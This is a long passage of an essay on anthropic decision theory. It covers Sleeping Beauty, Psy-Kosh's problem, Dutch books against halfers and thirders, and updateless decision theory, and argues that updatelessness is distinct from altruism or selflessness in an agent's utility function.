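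Yudkowsky (2009), in *Outlawing Anthropics*, credits the idea of dividing responsibility to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Psy-Kosh's problem was a reply to this post, which has its own puzzle about twenty copies of one person. A digit of pi that nobody present knows serves as a coin flip. On "heads", eighteen copies wake in green rooms and two in red ones, and on "tails" the numbers are reversed. The experimenter asks every copy in a green room whether to give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red one, and goes ahead if they all agree. Before the experiment, the expected value of this plan is ½ × (18 − 6) + ½ × (2 − 54) = −$20. A copy that wakes in a green room and updates to 90% heads calculates an expected value of 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = +$5.60.

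Yudkowsky at first suspected that the problem came from adding up the gains of a varying number of friends, but he then found that it also arises when nobody's welfare is at stake. In his example, the agent cares only about how many paperclips exist, and the bet creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. Before the experiment the bet is worth −1 paperclip, and after the update it seems to be worth 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6. With Bostrom's division, the agent is responsible for an eighteenth of the gain on heads and half the loss on tails, so the bet is worth 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.1 and the agent refuses.

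Yudkowsky's initial reaction to the suggestion was "Ewwww", which is understandable. Any one of Psy-Kosh's nine deciders could reduce the $1,000 to nothing by dissenting, so in the everyday sense she is responsible for all of it. The division gives the right answers, but it is hard to justify except as a way to cancel the update. An updateless agent doesn't need it, because the prior contains no factor of nine to cancel, so the agent values the plan of saying "yea" at $550.

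All ten players in Psy-Kosh's game want the charity to get as much as possible, and making them more generous wouldn't change any figure in the table. Their altruism doesn't prevent the mistake, because the mistake is in how they calculate the expected donation. They would make the same mistake in pursuing any other shared goal.

Fallenstein (2014), in *SUDT*, makes the same point with much higher stakes. Omega gathers a million people, all of whom want humanity to flourish, and tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of heads. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks all of them to choose H or T. If it lands tails, Omega asks only one of them, picked at random. If everyone it asks names the side that came up, Omega creates a benevolent AI. Otherwise it destroys the world.

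Before the toss, the plan of choosing T has a 99.9% chance of success. But being asked by Omega was certain on heads and had a one-in-a-million chance on tails, so for a person who is asked, the odds are now about 1,000 to 1 in favour of heads. Someone who acts on these odds and expects everyone else to do the same will choose H, which saves the world one time in a thousand. Fallenstein calls this the "probably counterfactual mugging". In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays for the sake of a world that its evidence has ruled out, whereas here it chooses T for the sake of worlds that its evidence has made very improbable, in most of which Omega asked somebody else.

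### Sleeping Beauty

In the puzzles so far, everyone agrees what the updated probability should be, at least where no one has been copied. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga introduced to philosophers in 2000, they disagree about it. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday without telling her what day it is, and then put her back to sleep. If the coin fell heads, the experiment ends there. If it fell tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When Beauty wakes up, how confident should she be that the coin fell heads?

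Halfers say the probability of heads is ½ because Sleeping Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up at least once, so she learns nothing new about the fair coin by waking. Thirders say it is ⅓ because only one of the three wakings she can't tell apart (Monday after heads, Monday after tails and Tuesday after tails) follows heads. If the experiment were run many times, about a third of her wakings would come after heads.

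In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) states the general principle behind each answer. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer gives each possible world the same probability an outsider would, and within each world reasons as if picked at random from the observers who exist there. Beauty then gives heads ½, and Monday and Tuesday after tails ¼ each. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the observer reasons as if picked at random from all the observers who might exist in any possible world. Each of the three wakings then gets ⅓, so tails gets ⅔. SSA also requires choosing a reference class, the set of those who count as fellow observers. For now, it consists of all of Beauty's wakings in the experiment.

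### Four prices for one coupon

Armstrong turns the puzzle into a decision. Each time Beauty wakes, the experimenters offer to sell her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails. Suppose she wants to make as much money as possible over the whole experiment. What is the most she should pay for each coupon?

A price of x loses her x on heads, when she buys once. On tails it gains her 1 − x at each of two wakings. The value of a policy of buying is therefore

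½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

which is positive as long as x is below ⅔. On Sunday she would want to pay up to about 67 pence.

When she wakes up, the price she will pay depends both on how she updates and on whether she counts her choice at the other waking as matching this one. Under EDT she does, because her decision now is excellent evidence of her decision on the other day, so on tails she expects to gain 2(1 − x). Under CDT she holds the other day's choice fixed and counts only the coupon in front of her.

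| Beliefs and rule | Value of buying at price x | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| SIA with EDT | ⅔ × 2(1 − x) − ⅓ × x | 4/5 |
| SIA with CDT | ⅔ × (1 − x) − ⅓ × x | 2/3 |
| SSA with EDT | ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x | 2/3 |
| SSA with CDT | ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x | 1/2 |
| Best policy under the prior | ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x | 2/3 |

If Beauty combines SIA with EDT, she makes the same mistake as the deciders who said "yea". She counts the second waking after tails twice, by raising the probability of tails from ½ to ⅔ and then doubling the gain. If the coupon costs 75 pence, she buys it and loses an average of 12.5 pence per experiment. If she combines SSA with CDT, she makes the opposite mistake and leaves out the second waking. She then refuses a coupon at 60 pence that would have earned her an average of 10 pence. With either of the two combinations that match the best policy, she counts the second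 waking once, in the probability or in the gain.

Undercounting can also lead to a losing bet. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* discusses a bet that wins Beauty $60 on heads and loses her $40 at each of her two wakings on tails. A halfer who follows EDT values it at ½ × 60 − ½ × 80 = −$10 and declines. A halfer who considers only the bet in front of her values it at ½ × 60 − ½ × 40 = +$10 and accepts, even though accepting at every waking loses $10 on average.

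Armstrong notes that a halfer who follows EDT will generally make the same decisions as a thirder who follows CDT, so an onlooker can't infer her beliefs or her decision rule from her bets. He concludes that probability is the wrong tool for such cases and that we should look for the right decision directly. His answer of ⅔ depends on what Beauty wants, and the best price may be different for copies that care differently about one another.

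### Bets that lose whatever happens

A person who overpays for a coupon loses money only on average. Accepting a Dutch book is a more damning failure. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone will accept one by one although together they guarantee a loss, and it is diachronic if the bets come at different times. *Beauty and the Bets* (Hitchcock 2004) uses a diachronic Dutch book to argue for the thirder answer. Such a book is easy to construct against a halfer who follows CDT. On Sunday she accepts a bet that wins $16 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At each waking she accepts another that wins $11 on heads and loses $10 on tails. She values each bet at 50 cents, but she ends up $4 poorer whether the coin lands heads (−15 + 11) or tails (16 − 10 − 10).

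R. A. Briggs showed in 2010 that changing the decision rule changes who is vulnerable to bets that guarantee a loss. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) restates Briggs's bets with a small adjustable margin, set to $1 here. On Sunday, Beauty is offered a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, for an expected value of $1.50. At each waking, she is offered a bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. A thirder who follows EDT reckons that on tails she will win this second bet twice, so she values it at ⅔ × 12 − ⅓ × 19, or about $1.67, and accepts. Across both bets she loses $2 whether the coin lands heads (17 − 19) or tails (12 − 14).

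A thirder who follows CDT would refuse the waking bet, because she values it at ⅔ × 6 − ⅓ × 19, a loss of $2.33. A halfer who follows EDT would also refuse it. Briggs concluded that evidential decision theorists should be halfers and causal decision theorists should be thirders. The same pairings appear in formal work on games where a single player forgets earlier moves. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies EDT with a generalised form of halfing, and a rival approach based on generalised thirding, as alternatives to picking the policy that is best in advance.

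An EDT agent who wants to avoid double counting by being a halfer also needs a rule for other cases, and the available rules have problems of their own. Of these, the Halfer Rule is the closest to not updating. An agent that follows it rules out only the worlds in which nobody makes her observation, and otherwise leaves the probabilities of worlds unchanged.

Suppose the experimenters paint Beauty's room. If the coin lands heads, they pick red or blue at random for her one waking. If it lands tails, they use one colour on Monday and the other on Tuesday, in random order. Beauty wakes in a red room. She was certain to wake in a red room at some point on tails, but only 50% likely to on heads, so the Halfer Rule now gives tails a probability of ⅔. The same reasoning gives ⅔ if the room is blue, so she can foresee on Sunday that she will favour tails whichever colour she sees, even though the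 colour has nothing to do with the coin.

This also brings the double counting back. The red room and the blue room give her equivalent problems, so her choice in one is still good evidence of her choice in the other. If she follows EDT, she will pay up to 80 pence for the coupon and accept both of Briggs's bets. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2017) uses another variant to argue that halfers and thirders who follow EDT are both open to a Dutch book. The argument requires that an act can be evidence about what the agent does when her information is different but symmetrical, as in the two coloured rooms. An evidential decision theorist could deny that, but it would be strange if the colour of the room broke the connection between two otherwise identical pieces of reasoning. *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer 2015)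 had already attacked the rule on other grounds.

SSA with all the wakings in its reference class handles the coloured rooms correctly. Half of Beauty's wakings are in red rooms on either result, at least on average, so her credence stays at ½. But in Yudkowsky's experiment, nine tenths of the copies are in green rooms on heads and one tenth on tails, so the same assumption gives a 90% credence in heads and leads to the losing bet. The Halfer Rule gets Yudkowsky's case right, because somebody wakes in a green room on either result. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have constructed a Dutch book against EDT agents who use SSA with a wide reference class. It seems no single reference class protects an EDT agent in every case.

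Oesterheld and Conitzer also proved that EDT combined with the narrowest reference class is compatible with the best plan made in advance. As DiGiovanni understands the proof, it requires that agents act identically if and only if they are in the same epistemic situation, and that each agent cares about the others' payoffs as much as her own. The coloured rooms example violates the first condition, because Beauty's choices match even though her observations differ.

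DiGiovanni also describes a case where agents are in the same situation but might act differently. God tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he puts a red jacket on one of ten people, chosen at random. If it lands tails, he puts one on all ten. Everyone in a red jacket can take a deal that pays, say, $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Someone who doesn't update on having a jacket, and whose choice tells her little about the others' choices, will value the deal at ½ × 5 − ½ × 1 = $2. But before the toss, she had only a one-in-ten chance of getting a jacket on heads, so the plan of accepting was worth ½ × 0.1 × 5 − ½ × 1 = −$0.25. Refusing to update was supposed to stop her from counting the ten people twice, but because her choice tells her little about theirs, she now fails to count them at all.

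### Whether updating is to blame

Yudkowsky first concluded that agents would want to rewrite themselves to avoid updating on "anthropic" evidence, which is evidence consisting of one's own existence or place in the world. He found such arguments from self-modification compelling but disliked this one's implication. Without anthropic evidence, he saw no way to reject the idea that he was a Boltzmann brain, a mind briefly assembled from chaos by random fluctuations. A commenter replied that an agent running UDT would never need to settle that question. It would observe only that choosing well does most of its good in worlds where it is not a Boltzmann brain.

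Psy-Kosh's version weakens the case against updating on anthropic evidence. A person who learns that she is a decider has learned an ordinary fact, like someone who draws a green marble from a bucket. If her mistake were a reason to stop updating on anthropic evidence, it would be a reason to stop updating on marbles too. She can instead keep the 90% as a belief without multiplying it by a donation that already reflects nine people's answers. Updateless choice avoids this double counting by using the prior throughout. CDT avoids it by leaving out the other people's answers, but the group may get stuck on "yea".

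In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examine how far the second approach extends by asking whether a causal agent with suitable beliefs about who and where it is could always find the best advance policy acceptable, even in Newcomb's problem. This builds on the suggestion that the agent might be the predictor's simulation. If the agent is the simulation, one-boxing causes the box to be filled with $1,000,000, and if it is real, one-boxing forgoes $1,000. An agent that gives each case a probability of ½ therefore finds one-boxing better on causal grounds by ½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500.

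Halfers and thirders disagree when the predictor is less reliable. Suppose it is right 75% of the time. The agent can imagine that the predictor tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads, and runs a simulation of the agent on tails. There is one chooser on heads and two on tails, as in Sleeping Beauty. A halfer thinks it ¼ likely that she is the simulation, and a thirder thinks it ⅓ likely. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had already shown that when all the dependence comes from exact copies, the best advance policy is always one that a causal agent with thirder beliefs can accept.

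Cooper and her co-authors extend this result to dependence of other kinds. They describe the dependence by a function that takes the agent's probability of choosing an act and gives the probability that the predictor, twin or other "dependant" chooses it. In one of their examples, Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who will wake up and choose twice with no memory of the other occasion. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, then each time Theodora does so with probability

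F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Dorothea gets exactly this function if she imagines that Theodora runs three simulations of her, follows the majority with probability 5/6, and does the opposite with probability 1/6. Two wakings with three simulations each make six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea should assign probability 1/7 to being real.

An exact model like this exists only when the function is a certain kind of polynomial. If the function is merely continuous, the agent can use a series of ever closer approximations, whose best policies converge on best policies for the original problem. If it is differentiable, Cooper and colleagues can assign the beliefs directly, without the agent having to imagine any simulations, using a rule they call Generalised Generalised Thirding. Every policy that is best in advance is then also acceptable to a causal agent with these beliefs.

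The theorems require that the agent can randomise and that, once the dependants' policies are fixed, their acts at different times are independent of each other. The function also can't have jumps, which rules out a predictor that treats even the smallest chance of two-boxing as if it were certain. The paper shows that, for some problems with jumps, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief will always make the best policy acceptable to a causal agent. Even where the theorems apply, they show only that the best policy is among those the agent can accept, and there may be others. For example, Psy-Kosh's causal deciders have the right beliefs and can accept "nay", but they can also accept "yea".

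### A defence of updating with EDT

DiGiovanni defends being a thirder who follows EDT, the combination that does worst in the coupon table. He agrees that such a Beauty will take both of Briggs's bets if they come one at a time, but denies that she makes a mistake at any point. If she can bind herself on Sunday, when she has nothing to update on yet, she will commit to taking the first bet and refusing the second. If she can't, she later wakes with only the second bet to decide about. By then she has good reason to think tails likely, and accepting is worth more to her than refusing. The two bets together guarantee a loss, which was relevant on Sunday, but on waking she can no longer choose between pairs of bets.

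The computer scientist Paul Christiano makes the charge of double counting with an example that involves no guaranteed loss. A calculator that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time displays "true" for a mathematical statement that he had thought 50% likely. He should now be 99% confident, and he thinks it is clear that he should bet at 99% odds too. Suppose that a hundred copies of him each have such a calculator, and that he cares equally about all their winnings. About 99 of them see "true" if the statement is true, and about one does if it is false. A copy that updates to 99%, and also counts all the copies that will bet as it does, would risk up to 99 × 99 = $9,801 to win $1. Under the prior, a policy of betting should risk at most $99 to win the same amount.

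DiGiovanni answers that betting odds need not match beliefs. An agent deciding on a bet should consider how likely each world is and how much depends on its choice there, including anything the choice determines without causing. He sees no principled objection to taking both into account. The point has some force, because odds and beliefs can differ in ordinary bets too. Someone who thinks tails ⅔ likely and knows that the stakes will double on tails should pay up to 80 pence for the coupon. If Beauty's ⅔ is a reasonable belief and her choice does settle two purchases, it is hard to say which step of her calculation is wrong. Her critics have to attack the belief or insist that she should still choose as she would have on Sunday.

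DiGiovanni considers both lines of attack. He thinks it "bizarrely ad hoc" to choose an updating rule because it fits one's decision theory. An agent unsure whether EDT or CDT is right would also have to be unsure how to interpret its evidence about a coin. Its beliefs would even depend on whether it was selfish, because the bets go wrong only for agents that care about one another's payoffs. He holds that beliefs have their own standards, and that reasonable arguments that don't involve betting support SIA and SSA.

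DiGiovanni accepts that someone may take choosing as one would have on Sunday as a basic principle, and says he can't call such a person wrong, but he doesn't share the principle. For him, a world in which the coin fell the other way doesn't exist, and he sees no reason to give it weight. As he points out, the agent who refuses to pay Omega reasons the same way. The Dutch book therefore adds less to the argument than it seems to. It will persuade people who already think a later choice should fit the best earlier plan, but others can say that Beauty did the best she could at each point.

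One critic in the comments compares SIA and EDT to two recipes for purple paint, one that adds red before the blue and one that adds it after. Either works, but following both adds red twice and doesn't make purple. Similarly, one can account for Beauty's extra waking by raising the probability of tails or by doubling the payoff, but doing both gives the wrong odds. DiGiovanni replies that the recipes have a common goal, while SIA is a theory of what to believe and EDT a theory of what to do. He also rejects the assumption that he is trying to produce "purple", which here means the best result as judged in advance. The comparison illustrates the arithmetic of double counting well, but it can't be used to establish that the advance standard is right, because the critic assumes that standard in making it.

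Wei Dai argues that an agent has a reason to make itself updateless if it expects its later self to update in ways it now dislikes. Over time most agents may do this or descend from agents that did, and Dai finds it odd that updating should be the correct way to reason if hardly anyone does it. DiGiovanni doesn't find it odd, because predecessors bound those agents but not him. Dai then asks what would stop DiGiovanni from acting as if he had resolved at fifteen to be updateless, since he failed to do so only because he hadn't heard of the idea. DiGiovanni answers that this would correct a mistake only from the point of view of some earlier self, not from his present one.

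Dai suggests that anthropic updating may be right for people with indexical values, who care specially about whoever "I" refers to. He considers it an open question whether anyone should have such values.

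## Selfish, altruistic and self-free utility functions, and how they differ from updatelessness

Caring specially about whoever "I" refers to is one way of being selfish, but not the only one. The updateless rule doesn't specify the utility function U, so whether it makes an agent selfless depends on what selfish and selfless utility functions look like, and on whether following the rule turns a selfish one into a selfless one.

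### Four utility functions

Take two people, Anna and Ben, and let a(E) and b(E) stand for how well each fares in a complete history E. Anna is the agent unless otherwise stated.

| Utility function | Formula | 3 units of welfare for Anna, or 4 for Ben? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed self-interest | U(E) = a(E) | 3 for Anna |
| Indexical self-interest | U(E) = a(E) if Anna is choosing, b(E) if Ben is choosing | Whichever goes to the chooser |
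| Altruistic | U(E) = a(E) + k × b(E), with k above 0 | 4 for Ben if k is above ¾ |
| Self-free | U(E) = c(E), the progress of some cause | Indifferent, unless the choice affects the cause |

Fixed self-interest refers to one individual, and nothing Anna observes later can change who that is. Applying indexical self-interest also requires knowing who is choosing. In the altruistic formula, k is the weight of Ben's welfare relative to Anna's. An impartial altruist has a k of 1, and most people who care about others at all probably have a k between 0 and 1 for a stranger.

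A self-free utility function gives no special place to the agent or its welfare. If Anna cares only about the number of trees in Norway, she may still look after her health and safety, but only because she has to be alive to plant trees. This category overlaps with impartial altruism, since an impartial altruist also gives herself no special place. Swapping Anna's fortunes with Ben's leaves a(E) + b(E) unchanged. The self-free agents discussed here are the clearer case because they value nobody's welfare for its own sake.

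People ordinarily use "selfless" for both altruists and people devoted to a cause. In *Anthropic decision theory I*, Armstrong (2011) uses the word only for agents that care about the state of the world but not about anyone's welfare, including their own. He sums up their attitude as "Save the rainforests" and the selfish agent's as "Give me that chocolate bar". He warns that selfless agents might not be nice, and thinks that patriots are arguably among them. His 2017 paper calls such agents "non-indexical" and imagines one obsessed with paperclips, shareholder value or the coming of the Messiah. This agent would let itself starve as readily as someone else if that helped the cause.

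The cause must be something in the world, not the agent's impression of it. A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?*, a post by Wei Dai, says he could care about the number of ducks in a pond near where he grew up, even though he can't see the pond. If he only wanted to believe there were many ducks, he could drug himself into believing it.

### "My country"

People who know who they are will usually act the same way under fixed and indexical self-interest, so the difference is easy to miss. Armstrong illustrates it with two nationalists who live in different countries and both believe "my country right or wrong". They could be alike in every other way, yet they would fight on opposite sides in a war between their countries. If each replaced "my country" with the country's name, such as France or Germany, their creeds would no longer match.

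Suppose the French nationalist loses his memory and wakes up in a hospital with no idea where he comes from. If his creed is to support France, he can go on doing so. If his creed is to support "my country", he has to find out which country that is, and a forged German passport might lead him to support Germany.

The same goes for "look after Anna" and "look after me". Two copies of Anna who each want the best for "me" describe their goal in the same words, but they will disagree over which of them should get a chocolate bar. They would agree if they both wanted the best for one particular Anna.

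Fixed self-interest has to pick Anna out somehow. Dai thinks this requires a detailed description of the agent, written into its utility function at its creation, and he points out that humans aren't born with such a description in their brains. A commenter replies that a pointer is enough. A file's address in a computer's memory keeps referring to the same data if someone moves the computer to another room, but on a different computer it refers to something else. Anna's brain could pick her out in this way without containing a description of her. This would be a problem only if someone copied her, because the pointer would then pick out a different person in each copy.

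Another commenter asks Dai whether the agent has to be the person it cares about, or whether it could be carried in that person's backpack or work over the internet. The formula U(E) = a(E) is the same in each case. Anna and a device in her backpack would have the same utility function, though people would call her selfish and the device devoted. Fixed self-interest fits the updateless rule without adjustment because the formula refers to a particular person rather than to "I". Indexical self-interest fits badly because U(E) can't take account of who is choosing, and copies with conflicting wishes can't share one function. From here on, "selfish" means fixed self-interest.

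### Adding people up

An altruist also needs a way to combine different people's welfare. A total altruist adds it up, in the spirit of Armstrong's slogan "Every happy child is a gift to the world". An average altruist divides the sum by the number of people. If Anna and Ben are both certain to exist, the two methods rank outcomes the same way, since halving every score doesn't change their order. The rankings can differ when the number of people depends on the outcome.

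Sleeping Beauty's coupon, which pays £1 if the coin fell tails, is such a case if Monday's Beauty and Tuesday's Beauty count as two people. Suppose she is a copy-altruist, an agent that values its copies' welfare as much as its own. In Armstrong's example, she would rather have a chocolate bar herself than let Cinderella have it, but she doesn't mind which Beauty eats it.

If she adds up the welfare of her copies, a plan of buying at price x is worth 1 − 3x/2, as it was when she simply wanted to make money, and she will pay up to 67 pence. If she averages, the two gains after tails count as one, and the plan is worth

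½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x

so she stops at 50 pence. The price rises again if her average includes other people, even though the bet doesn't affect them. With N others, the average gain on tails is 2(1 − x)/(N + 2) and the average loss on heads is x/(N + 1). These balance at a price of 2(N + 1)/(3N + 4), which is about 57 pence with one other person, 64 pence with eight, and just under 67 pence with a whole population.

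Beauty follows the best policy under her prior in all these cases, but the most she will pay for a coupon varies by 17 pence because her utility function differs. Different utility functions can also lead to the same price. A self-free Beauty who puts all her winnings into a cause will pay up to 67 pence, as will a copy-altruist who adds up the copies' winnings, so nobody could tell the two apart by the coupons they buy.

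### The argument from knowing loss

Someone who watches an updateless agent hand over $100 to Omega might reason as follows:

1. The updateless agent knows that paying will leave it $100 poorer and bring it nothing.
2. Whoever knowingly accepts a loss does not value their own good.
3. Therefore the updateless agent does not value its own good.

The first premise is true in the world where the coin fell tails. The second fails for a selfish updateless agent, because that agent doesn't judge paying to be worse for itself. It compares policies, and under the prior the policy of paying leaves it $4,950 better off on average than the policy of refusing. Accepting the second premise means treating the loss in one world as the value of the policy, which is positive. The premise sounds plausible because it brings to mind a person who takes an option she judges worse for herself. If she isn't making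 a mistake, something other than her own good must be moving her.

The mistake is easier to see with an explicit weight on the agent's own welfare. Let U(E) = m × a(E), where m is how much the agent values its own welfare, and suppose it cares about nothing else. Paying then beats refusing by 4,950 × m, so the agent pays if m is positive. If m is zero, every policy scores zero and it has no reason to pay. Concern for its own welfare is therefore this agent's only reason to pay, and an agent that fitted the argument's conclusion would be indifferent to Omega's offer.

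The payment is somewhat like an insurance premium. A homeowner whose house didn't burn down this year has lost the premium, but nobody concludes that she doesn't care about herself. The comparison is imperfect because she paid before she knew whether there would be a fire, whereas the updateless agent pays after learning that the coin fell tails. A critic can fairly say that this difference makes paying irrational. But that is an objection to the probabilities the agent uses, and an agent that uses the wrong probabilities can still be selfish.

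An updateless agent may also knowingly take a loss that benefits no one else. *Updateless Decision Theory* describes Alice, who threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Bob steals a small amount. Under CDT, Alice should let it go, because revenge is costly and can't undo the theft. Under UDT, she should carry out the threat, provided that Bob was unlikely to steal from someone who would carry it out.

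Suppose the theft costs Alice $20 and revenge would cost her another $100. If Bob would certainly rob someone who lets it go, but has only a 5% chance of robbing someone who takes revenge, then a policy of revenge costs her 0.05 × $120 = $6 on average, compared with $20 for letting it go. If Bob steals anyway, Alice knowingly gives up $100 to beat him, and nobody else is affected. The second premise then implies that she doesn't value her own good, even though she adopted the policy to protect her own money.

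### Four agents and two problems

Showing that the argument fails doesn't show that its conclusion is false. That requires an example of an agent that is updateless but clearly not selfless. Showing that neither property implies the other also requires an agent that is altruistic but clearly not updateless. Combining two utility functions with two decision rules gives four agents. Two are selfish, with U(E) = a(E), and two are altruistic, with U(E) = a(E) + b(E). In each pair, one agent updates and the other is updateless.

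Counterfactual mugging can test an agent's decision rule, but it needs a small change. If Omega keeps the $100, an altruist might pay simply because Omega would enjoy having it. For example, an updating altruist who thought each dollar did Omega twice as much good as it did her would value paying at −100 + 200 = 100 and hand over the money, so her choice would reflect her altruism instead of her decision rule. Armstrong avoids the same problem in his coupon bets by having a non-conscious machine offer them and supposing that the value is created or destroyed rather than transferred. The mugging can be changed in the same way by having Omega burn the $100 and making the $10,000 newly created money.

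With the repair, nothing in the problem affects Ben, so b(E) drops out of the comparison. Both updating agents therefore refuse, as before, and both updateless agents pay. If the altruists would give any money they had to someone who needed it twice as much, all their figures would double, but neither choice would change.

The other problem tests values. A coin toss decides whether Anna or a stranger receives $10 to divide between them, and Anna learns that she has received it. A dollar is worth twice as much to the stranger as to her, perhaps because he is poorer. Nobody has predicted what she will do, and the stranger's reasoning has nothing in common with hers, so her choice is no evidence of what he would have done.

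If Anna gives away g dollars, she keeps 10 − g and the stranger gains the equivalent of 2g. The altruist's score is (10 − g) + 2g = 10 + g, which is highest when she gives him all $10. The selfish agent's score is 10 − g, so she gives nothing. Being updateless makes no difference to this. Under the prior, selfish Anna rates a policy of giving g at

½ × (10 − g) + ½ × s

where s is whatever the stranger would give her if he had the money. Because s doesn't depend on g, her best policy is still to keep everything. For the altruistic Anna, too, the half of the sum in which the stranger has the money is the same whatever she plans to do with hers.

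| Agent | Counterfactual mugging, money burned and prize newly made | Dividing $10 with an uncorrelated stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, updating | Refuses | Keeps it |
| Selfish, updateless | Pays | Keeps it |
| Altruistic, updating | Refuses | Gives it away |
| Altruistic, updateless | Pays | Gives it away |

Neither updatelessness nor altruism implies the other. The selfish updateless agent pays Omega and keeps the stranger's share, while the altruistic updating agent refuses to pay Omega and gives the stranger their share.

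The same method works for self-free values. Suppose an agent cares only about trees and can plant one for every dollar it has. It pays Omega if it is updateless and refuses if it updates. Either way, it keeps the $10 unless the stranger would plant more trees with the money. Having no self in one's utility function is therefore separate from both updatelessness and altruism.

The table allows for cases in which a selfish agent and an altruist act alike. The example excludes such a case by assuming that the stranger is uncorrelated with Anna. If he reasoned as she does, s would depend on g, and a selfish updateless Anna might gain from a policy of sharing.

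Whether a selfish agent can be updateless seems to depend on its design. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai lists three possible designs for a selfish agent and says that two of them refuse to pay Omega. One of these is an agent whose utility depends on what it perceives, like AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learner. The third design avoids this problem through fixed self-interest, meaning an unchanging utility function with a description of the agent built in.

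A commenter complained that Dai seemed to be using "selfish" to mean "not updateless". The commenter said that selfishness usually means caring about the welfare of a particular individual, including the versions of that individual in worlds that didn't come about. Such an agent, the commenter argued, can still be reflectively consistent, meaning that by its own standards it has no wish to replace its values or its decision rule. Dai answered that he meant "not updateless" to explain how people come to care more about themselves than about others, not to define selfishness. He doubts that human selfishness works like the design that pays, but he doesn't deny that such an agent is possible.

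### Updating without a self

Updating can make even an agent with no self-concern depart from its own best plan, as a version of counterfactual mugging in *SUDT* shows. Omega tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads, and it lands heads. Omega then asks the agent to choose H or T. If the agent chooses H, Omega creates a benevolent AI, and if it chooses T, Omega destroys the world. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have predicted what the agent would choose after heads and done the reverse, creating the AI if it predicted T and destroying the world if it predicted H.

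A policy of choosing T saves the world 999 times in 1,000, and a policy of choosing H saves it once in 1,000. An agent that has seen heads and updated is certain that H will save the world, so it chooses H. In the discussion under *SUDT*, Fallenstein says the agent will do this even if it is "completely selfless", because it is trying to do what is best for the world. Its choice is wrong when judged by the plan it would have made before the toss, and caring more about humanity would not change that choice.

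Changing what the agent cares about changes the payoffs, from dollars to trees or the survival of the world, but the agent still gives tails zero probability once it has updated. Psy-Kosh's deciders went wrong in a similar way, even though they all wanted to help the same charity.

Some conflicts between earlier and later choices come from values. *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the example of hyperbolic discounting, in which people value a reward in inverse proportion to how far off it is. Someone who discounts this way and is offered either $100 in 52 weeks or $200 in 53 weeks compares 100/52 with 200/53 and prefers to wait for the $200. When the $100 is only half a week away, she compares 100/0.5 = 200 with 200/1.5 = 133 and prefers the $100. She could remove this conflict by changing her values so that each week of delay reduces a reward by the same percentage. An agent facing Omega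 can't remove its conflict by becoming less selfish, since Fallenstein's agent isn't selfish at all and still has it.

People disagree about whether there is anything to cure. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni bases his doubts on time-slice rationality, the view that "you" aren't in principle a single decision-maker across time. The four-agent table doesn't depend on the answer, because it records what each agent does, not whether the agent is right to do it.

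Changing an agent's values can make its earlier and later choices agree, but the change has to be unusual. A commenter on *SUDT* proposes a decider who very much wants a good outcome in the world he lives in and is indifferent to what happens in other worlds. He is in the world where the coin landed heads, so what Omega would have done on tails doesn't matter to him, and he chooses H. An updateless agent with this utility function would also choose H, because its choice makes no difference to the tails part of the sum.

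This indifference has to be nearly complete. Suppose the difference between a good and a bad outcome in the other worlds matters to the decider a fraction f as much as the same difference in his own. Choosing T is then better under the prior if 0.999 × f is greater than 0.001, so f only has to exceed about a thousandth. At the stakes of the original mugging, a selfish updateless agent pays if it values a dollar in the heads world at more than a cent in its own. Fixed self-interest, as defined by a(E), counts Anna's welfare in full in every history, including those her evidence has ruled out.

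The commenter concluded that the theory might need an extra rule to exclude selfish or parochial utility functions, perhaps a veil of ignorance about who the decider is. Fallenstein replied that an agent's values are part of the problem description and that a decision theory shouldn't constrain them. Someone who doesn't care about a good future unless he gets to take part in it should choose H, which is also what the updateless theory recommends. The commenter's extra rule would be unnecessary if updatelessness already made an agent selfless.

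## Whether updating is a change in what one cares about

An agent that follows the updateless rule exactly but cares only about its own world refuses to pay Omega, as an updating agent does. The two also behave alike in many cases other than Omega's games, and this is the best reason to suspect that updatelessness is a matter of values. An agent that has updated can usually be described instead as one that has kept its prior and stopped caring about the worlds its evidence rules out.

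### Two descriptions of the same choice

Let u(w, a) be the utility of world w if the agent responds to an observation x with act a. Let p be the prior probability of observing x, and suppose that p is above zero and doesn't depend on the act. An updating agent drops the worlds that x rules out, divides the probabilities of the others by p, and picks the act with the highest

m(a) = Σ [P(w)/p] × u(w, a), over the worlds that fit x

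Now take an agent that keeps its prior but assigns the same utility, c, to every world that x rules out, whatever happens there. It picks the act with the highest

V(a) = p × m(a) + (1 − p) × c

The second term is the same for every act and p is positive, so the act with the highest m also has the highest V, and the two agents always make the same choice. This holds whether c is zero or a billion, because a constant represents indifference to those worlds, not dislike of them.

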